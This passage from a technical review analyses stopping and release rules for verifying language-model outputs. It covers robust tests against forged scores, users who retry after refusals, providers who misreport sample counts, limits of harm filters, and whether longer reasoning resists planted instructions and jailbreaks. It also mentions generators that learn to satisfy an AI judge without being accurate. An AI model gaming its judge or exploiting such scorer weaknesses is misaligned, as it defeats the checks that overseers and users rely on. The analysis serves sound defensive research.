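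At thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the system stopped after the first answer to all 100 questions. The model must therefore have reported at least 0.9 confidence on every question in the 0.9 run, in which 77% of its answers were right. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 to be more careful would have changed nothing. Stopping early did no measurable harm on these questions, because revising the answers didn't improve them.

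The system could also stop when the model reviewed its answer and confirmed it. This signal was more useful but still weak. On 500 questions, the model confirmed 92% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. A confirmation therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio in Wald's test by only 1.5, and raises the chance that an answer is right from 74% to 81%. Even if repeated confirmations were independent, it would take twelve in a row to reach a ratio of 95.

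Other AI judges can be just as lenient. In data that Iyengar analysed, a judge chosen at random from eight accepted 93% of right answers to competition mathematics problems and 51% of wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

### What recalibration can repair

If a score is too high by a predictable amount, an operator can correct it. The operator usually groups labelled outputs by score, measures the share that are right in each group, and uses that share as the new score. For the confidence test, this would turn every declared confidence of 0.9 or more into about 0.77. A system that requires a score of 0.9 for release would then no longer release everything, but a score that is the same for every answer still can't separate right answers from wrong ones, however well calibrated it is.

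A model's calibration can improve while its confidence gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to report better confidence on six sets of questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all 18 combinations of model and question set. But in five of them, AUC, the chance that a random right answer receives more confidence than a random wrong one, fell. For one model on a set of mathematics questions, the gap narrowed from 13.2 to 4.3 percentage points while AUC fell from 79% to 66%.

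The training target helps explain this limit. Each model learned to predict how much its own sampled answers agree, weighted by its original confidence in them, without any labels showing which answers were right. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer would therefore learn to be confident in it.

Better calibration also did little for the stopping rule in some tests. With Llama-3.1-8B and an average of 16 samples per question, stopping on high confidence scored 83.6% on the mathematics questions, compared with 81.0% for best-of-N. The same rule scored 83.4% when it used the untrained model's confidence. A threshold chosen to meet a sample budget depends mostly on the order of the scores, so correcting their values adds little.

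Recalibration works well when all of a scorer's scores shift together. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For 16 of 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would give. An operator who changes the model should therefore reset the threshold. Unit tests have no threshold to reset, so fixing their false passes requires writing better tests.

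Calibration on average across prompts isn't enough for a rule that samples repeatedly. In the two-type example, an operator who labels first-attempt passes finds that 98% are right and may assign every pass a score of 0.98. That score is calibrated for first attempts, but on the tenth attempt only 17% of passes are right. Calibrating the score separately for every prompt would fix this, but nobody has enough labels for each prompt to do so. It would also remove the winner's curse, because a score of 0.9 would mean a 90% chance of being right even for the highest of 100 scores.

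Averaging error rates over prompts also misleads operators deciding how much to check. Iyengar's method, using rates averaged over a set of science questions, predicted that replacing a single judge call with the majority verdict of nine would raise accuracy by 10.0 percentage points with 64 samples per question. The actual gain was 4.8 points. A version that kept separate error rates for each question in the labelled data predicted 4.6 points.

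The labels should therefore come from outputs that the complete rule would release, with the attempt number recorded. In the two-type example, only 34 in 10,000 prompts produce their first pass on the tenth attempt, so collecting 100 such passes to label would take about 29,000 prompts. A limit of three attempts makes those labels unnecessary and loses only about 2% of the right answers that the system could eventually release.

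## Adversaries that target the scorer or the stopping rule

Error rates measured on ordinary traffic can understate the risk from an adversary who searches for the scorer's weak spots, because ordinary bad outputs hit those spots only by chance. The running example's verifier passes 30% of harmful outputs on average. If it always passes one kind of harm, an attacker who finds that kind and requests nothing else gets a false pass rate of 100%.

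What adversaries can do, and which guarantee they can break, depends on what they control:

| The adversary controls | What they can do | Assumption that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt | Choose requests that the scorer handles badly, and try again after a refusal | Exchangeability with the calibration prompts, and independence between attempts |
| The generator | Produce bad outputs that the scorer overrates | Dominance: new failures score no higher than past ones |
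| Some of the scores | Turn fails into passes, or passes into fails | A known distribution of scores for harmful outputs |
| The service that runs the rule | Misreport how many samples the rule needed | Honest reporting |

One person can hold several of these positions. A user who writes the prompt also influences the scores if the output contains text that sways an AI judge. The generator can mislead the scorer without anyone intending it, as when Zhou's small models learned to satisfy a judge without becoming more accurate. Even an honest generator produces some overrated outputs that best-of-N can pick, and a hostile one can produce many more.

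### Tests that allow for corrupted scores

In 1965, the statistician Peter Huber proposed a version of Wald's test for data in which a share ε of the observations could come from any distribution. His test clips each likelihood ratio to stay between a lower and an upper limit, which move closer together as ε grows. Huber proved that clipping gives the best worst-case trade-off between the two kinds of error, but he didn't explain how to set the stopping thresholds for a chosen error rate such as 1%.

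Saha and Ramdas turn the clipped ratio into an e-process. They divide it by an upper bound on its average for a harmful output under the allowed corruption. The resulting multiplier averages at most 1, so Ville's inequality still limits false release. The corruption can change from one score to the next and depend on all earlier scores, so the guarantee covers an attacker who watches the verdicts and adapts.

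The same division works for the running example's unclipped ratios. Suppose the system releases an output when the evidence reaches 100. With clean scores, each pass multiplies the evidence by 3, and five straight passes bring it to 243. Now suppose an attacker can replace each score with probability up to 20%. For a harmful output, a genuine score multiplies the evidence by 1 on average and a forged one by at most 3, so the average multiplier is at most

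0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The system therefore divides every factor by 1.4. A pass now multiplies the evidence by 2.14, so six straight passes give 97 and a seventh gives 207. Release now takes seven straight passes, two more than before. If the attacker raised the pass rate of harmful outputs from 30% to 44%, the original test would release 5.8% of them within 30 scores, and the seven-pass test would release about 0.5%.

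An attacker who sees each genuine verdict before deciding whether to change it is more dangerous, because they can use all their changes on failing verdicts. The pass rate of harmful outputs could then reach 50%. The divisor rises to 1.57, and release requires eight consecutive passes.

Division alone doesn't protect acceptable outputs from an attacker who wants to block them. The attacker could turn passes into fails and lower their pass rate from 90% to 72%. With the factors divided by 1.4, the evidence for such an output would then shrink on average, so the system would never release many of them. Clipping prevents this. For ε = 20%, Huber's limits are 1.64 for a pass and 0.5 for a fail. Ten straight passes are then needed for release, but a fail reduces the evidence much less, and the system still releases an acceptable output under attack after about 30 scores on average.

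Clipped tests are designed for the worst case and are slow when the attack is weaker. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) describes a test that estimates the actual distribution of scores from earlier ones and adjusts its bets accordingly. Suppose corruption could raise the pass rate of harmful outputs to 50% and lower that of acceptable ones to 70%, but an acceptable output in fact passes 90% of the time. A test built for the 70% case needs about 18 scores to reach evidence of 100, while one built for the true rate would need about 13. The adaptive test has to estimate the rate, which by the paper's bound can reduce its evidence by a factor of up to n + 1 after n pass/fail scores. It could therefore take about 21 scores, and its advantage appears only in longer tests.

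If used as a release rule, the adaptive test would also eventually release an output that fails every check. Its alternative hypothesis covers every pass rate outside the range allowed for harmful outputs, which here is 10% to 50%. A pass rate of zero is outside that range, so each failed check would eventually add to the evidence against "harmful". A release rule would need to count only evidence of a high pass rate. The method also requires a finite number of possible scores, a known score distribution for harmful outputs and a known limit on corruption.

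Corruption also limits what an auditor can learn. In *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, Wang and Ramdas (2023) construct intervals for an average that stay valid under both corruption and continuous monitoring. They point out that no such interval can shrink to zero width. If an attacker can change 1 label in 1,000, an auditor can't establish that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000, however many labels come back clean, because the attacker may have relabeled harmful outputs as clean at that rate.

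### What the corruption model leaves out

The seven-pass test assumes that each score has at most a 20% chance of being false, whatever came before. Limiting false scores to 20% of the total does not guarantee this. An attacker who can forge any six of 30 scores can forge the first six. The evidence then stands at 97, and a single genuine pass releases the output, so a harmful output has at least a 30% chance of release.

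If the number of forged scores is fixed, the system can raise the threshold instead. An attacker who can forge m scores, but must choose them before seeing the genuine verdicts, can multiply the evidence by at most 3^m. Allowing for six forged scores requires eleven straight passes. A similar calculation works for votes. Changing one vote can cut the leader's margin over the runner-up by two, and MARS uses the same count for traces that may switch answers.

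No version of the test helps with an output on which every score is wrong. The earlier judge, for example, always passes 2% of harmful outputs. That is well within a 20% allowance averaged over all harmful outputs, but the system releases every output in that 2% after seven passes. Even if the system adds a check with different blind spots, an attacker who knows about it will look for outputs that pass both.

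### Users who try again

A limit on false release for one output or one prompt starts afresh with the next request. If each attempt leads to a false release with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false release in k attempts is

1 − (1 − r)^k

| False release rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
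| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The rate r combines the chance that the model produces a harmful output, which can be small on any single sample, with the chance that the system releases it. An attacker who wants instructions for doing harm may need only one success.

Assuming that attempts are independent can make the formula's estimate too high or too low. If a user repeats a request that the system always blocks, extra attempts don't increase the chance of success. If the user learns from each refusal, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first.

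An operator worried about users who keep trying should therefore cap each user's total chance of a false release and divide that cap among their attempts. With a cap of 1% over 100 attempts, each attempt can have a limit of 0.01%. The total chance stays within 1% even when the attempts depend on each other, as long as each limit holds whatever happened earlier. In the running example with clean scores, the evidence threshold rises from 100 to 10,000, and release takes nine straight passes instead of five.

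If the number of attempts is unknown, the operator can give attempt k a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the budget. These shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) never add up to more than the whole budget. With a budget of 1%, the first attempt needs five passes in a row, the tenth needs nine and the hundredth needs thirteen. The required number of passes grows slowly because each pass triples the evidence.

Under a per-user budget, someone who makes thousands of legitimate requests faces stricter checks than a newcomer, and an attacker can reset the count by opening a new account. Several attackers can also share what they learn. An operator could reduce the burden on ordinary users by counting only requests in sensitive areas toward the budget, but the limit would then cover only those requests. Rejections are also useful evidence, so after several of them an operator can send the user's next outputs to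 an audit.

### Providers who are paid for every sample

The provider running the stopping rule may also have a reason to cheat. Customers usually pay for the tokens a model generates, so the provider earns more when self-consistency takes more samples. A customer might ask the provider to commit to a published stopping rule and show every sample. The customer could then check that the provider did not keep sampling after the rule's stopping condition was met.

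Qiu and colleagues show that this check isn't enough. A provider can keep sampling after the rule requires it to stop, then report real model outputs in a false order that makes each one look necessary.

Close votes offer the most room for this. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and Adaptive-Consistency (ASC) stops after four matching votes for the first. By Qiu and colleagues' lower bound, the provider can add at least 1.6 samples on average if nobody audits the order. If the split is 90% to 10%, the bound is only 0.14. In tests with ASC, the number of extra samples per question varied enormously:

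| Model and questions | Median | 90th percentile | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, grade-school mathematics | 0 | 5 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, competition mathematics | 5 | 63 | 101.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition mathematics | 3 | 56 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, graduate-level science | 0 | 7 | 18.2 |

The averages exceed the 90th percentiles because a few questions received hundreds or thousands of extra samples. A customer who looked at typical questions would see little wrong.

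These figures already account for an audit. The auditor knows the model's answer probabilities and the provider's method, and computes how much more likely the reported sequence is under cheating than under honest sampling. The auditor raises an alarm if this ratio reaches 10, which keeps the chance of accusing an honest provider on a given question below 10%. But the provider can compute the same ratio and stop adding samples just before it reaches 10.

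Auditing many questions together is harder to evade. The auditor multiplies the ratios from successive questions, and the product is an e-process if the provider is honest. A cheating provider has to keep the product below 10, which limits how often and how heavily it can overcharge. However, honest answers tend to lower the product, so a provider could be honest for a while and cheat later. The auditor would also need to test recent questions separately and correct for the extra tests. If the provider reorders samples in some other way, the auditor can test whether the order looks exchangeable, but that test has less power.

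The same trick works for adaptive best-of-N, where a provider could also add samples and make them look necessary. Qiu and colleagues tested a rule that stops at the first sample scoring at least 1.25 times the median. They leave the design of an audit for this case to future work, since it would have to evaluate a sequence of continuous scores.

The proposed defences that don't rely on statistics are trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs. They let a provider prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing all of it, and both are more practical for models with public weights than for proprietary ones. A fixed price per answer would remove the incentive to add samples, but the provider would then gain by stopping too early.

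### Whether a filter can remove all harm

Even with an honest provider and clean scores, an attacker might find harmful outputs that no computationally feasible scorer recognises. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish certain adversarial prompts from harmless ones. It also describes a setting in which filtering outputs is computationally intractable. This resembles Cho and Sun's result that no rule can separate tasks with identical scores, except that here the difference exists but is too hard to compute.

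Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, use this work to argue for a floor on harm. Their argument has three steps:

1. Safety training makes harmful outputs less likely but leaves their probability above zero.
2. A filter can make only a limited number of queries to the model, q, before it selects an output.
3. Some harmful outputs will therefore get through, at a rate above some positive constant that depends on q.

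The conclusion depends on the filter being required to select one of the model's outputs. A system releases no harmful outputs if it always abstains, or if it abstains whenever a perfect verifier rejects all its samples. Even if the system can't abstain, the floor can be negligible. If 30% of outputs for a prompt are harmful and a perfect scorer picks the best of 16 independent samples, the system releases a harmful one only if all 16 are harmful, which happens about 4 times in a billion.

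The first step is plausible for most models, but a probability above zero could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. A stopping rule with a limit of α already accepts that some harm will get through, so the size of the floor matters more than whether there is one.

The hardness results concern the worst case. One theorem uses standard cryptographic assumptions to construct models whose harmful outputs depend on a hidden key. It doesn't show that ordinary harmful text has this property, and people can often recognise such text. The theorem would matter more if a model and an attacker could share a code that the filter can't read. Another theorem gives a lower bound on harm that is inversely proportional to the number of queries, so more filtering can keep lowering that bound.

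Dutt and colleagues also measured harm on adversarial prompts. Their simplest filter draws up to q outputs and returns the one with the lowest risk score:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

They describe these rates as levelling off above zero. But the last step still removed a quarter of the largest model's remaining harm, so the results don't establish a floor at 9%. Keyword rules supplied both the filter's scores and the final labels, and no person checked the labels. If the two sets of rules were identical, the remaining 9% would be prompts on which all 64 outputs looked harmful, which are the cases in which a system should abstain. The experiment is good evidence that choosing the least suspicious output is a poor safety measure,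 but it provides little evidence about filters that can withhold every output.

### Whether more reasoning makes a model harder to attack

Extra compute can also let a model reason for longer before it answers or judges an output. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. On tasks where the correct behaviour was unambiguous, such as solving a sum while ignoring instructions in a marked block of text, attacks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

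Longer reasoning didn't help much with requests for harmful information. Attackers could often reword a request so that answering it no longer clearly broke the rules, and more reasoning doesn't resolve ambiguity in the rules.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels. If attempts were independent, these averages would mean that an attacker succeeds within 25 attempts 91% of the time at the lowest level and 68% at the highest, so the extra reasoning helps but doesn't stop an attacker who keeps trying.

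Adaptive reasoning gives attackers another target because the model decides how long to think. Zaremba and colleagues found that some prompts made a model reason less and become easier to attack. They also found that, at all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. An operator can set a minimum amount of reasoning and send cases of unusual length to another check, rather than treat long reasoning as proof of a careful check.

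*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 12 open models. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Resistance to attempts to extract secret text also improved, but refusal of harmful requests barely changed.

The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues counted failures in the reasoning itself, which matter if the attacker can read it. For one 14-billion-parameter model, resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. The retry formula explains the direction, because if every token has some small chance of revealing something harmful, a longer text is more likely to do so. The practical damage depends on the attack. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, but a model can mention a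 planted instruction in its reasoning and still refuse to follow it.

Later results are mixed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds most to models that are already robust, so it can't replace safety training. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested OpenAI reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, and found no consistent relation between reasoning effort and attack success. With one restriction on the models' tools, attacks succeeded at least 76% of the time at every effort setting. For OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra, *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports attack success rates at low effort of 19.4% after one attempt and 48.4% after ten. At high effort the rates were 17.6% and 43.6%, so retrying raised the success rate far more than extra reasoning lowered it.
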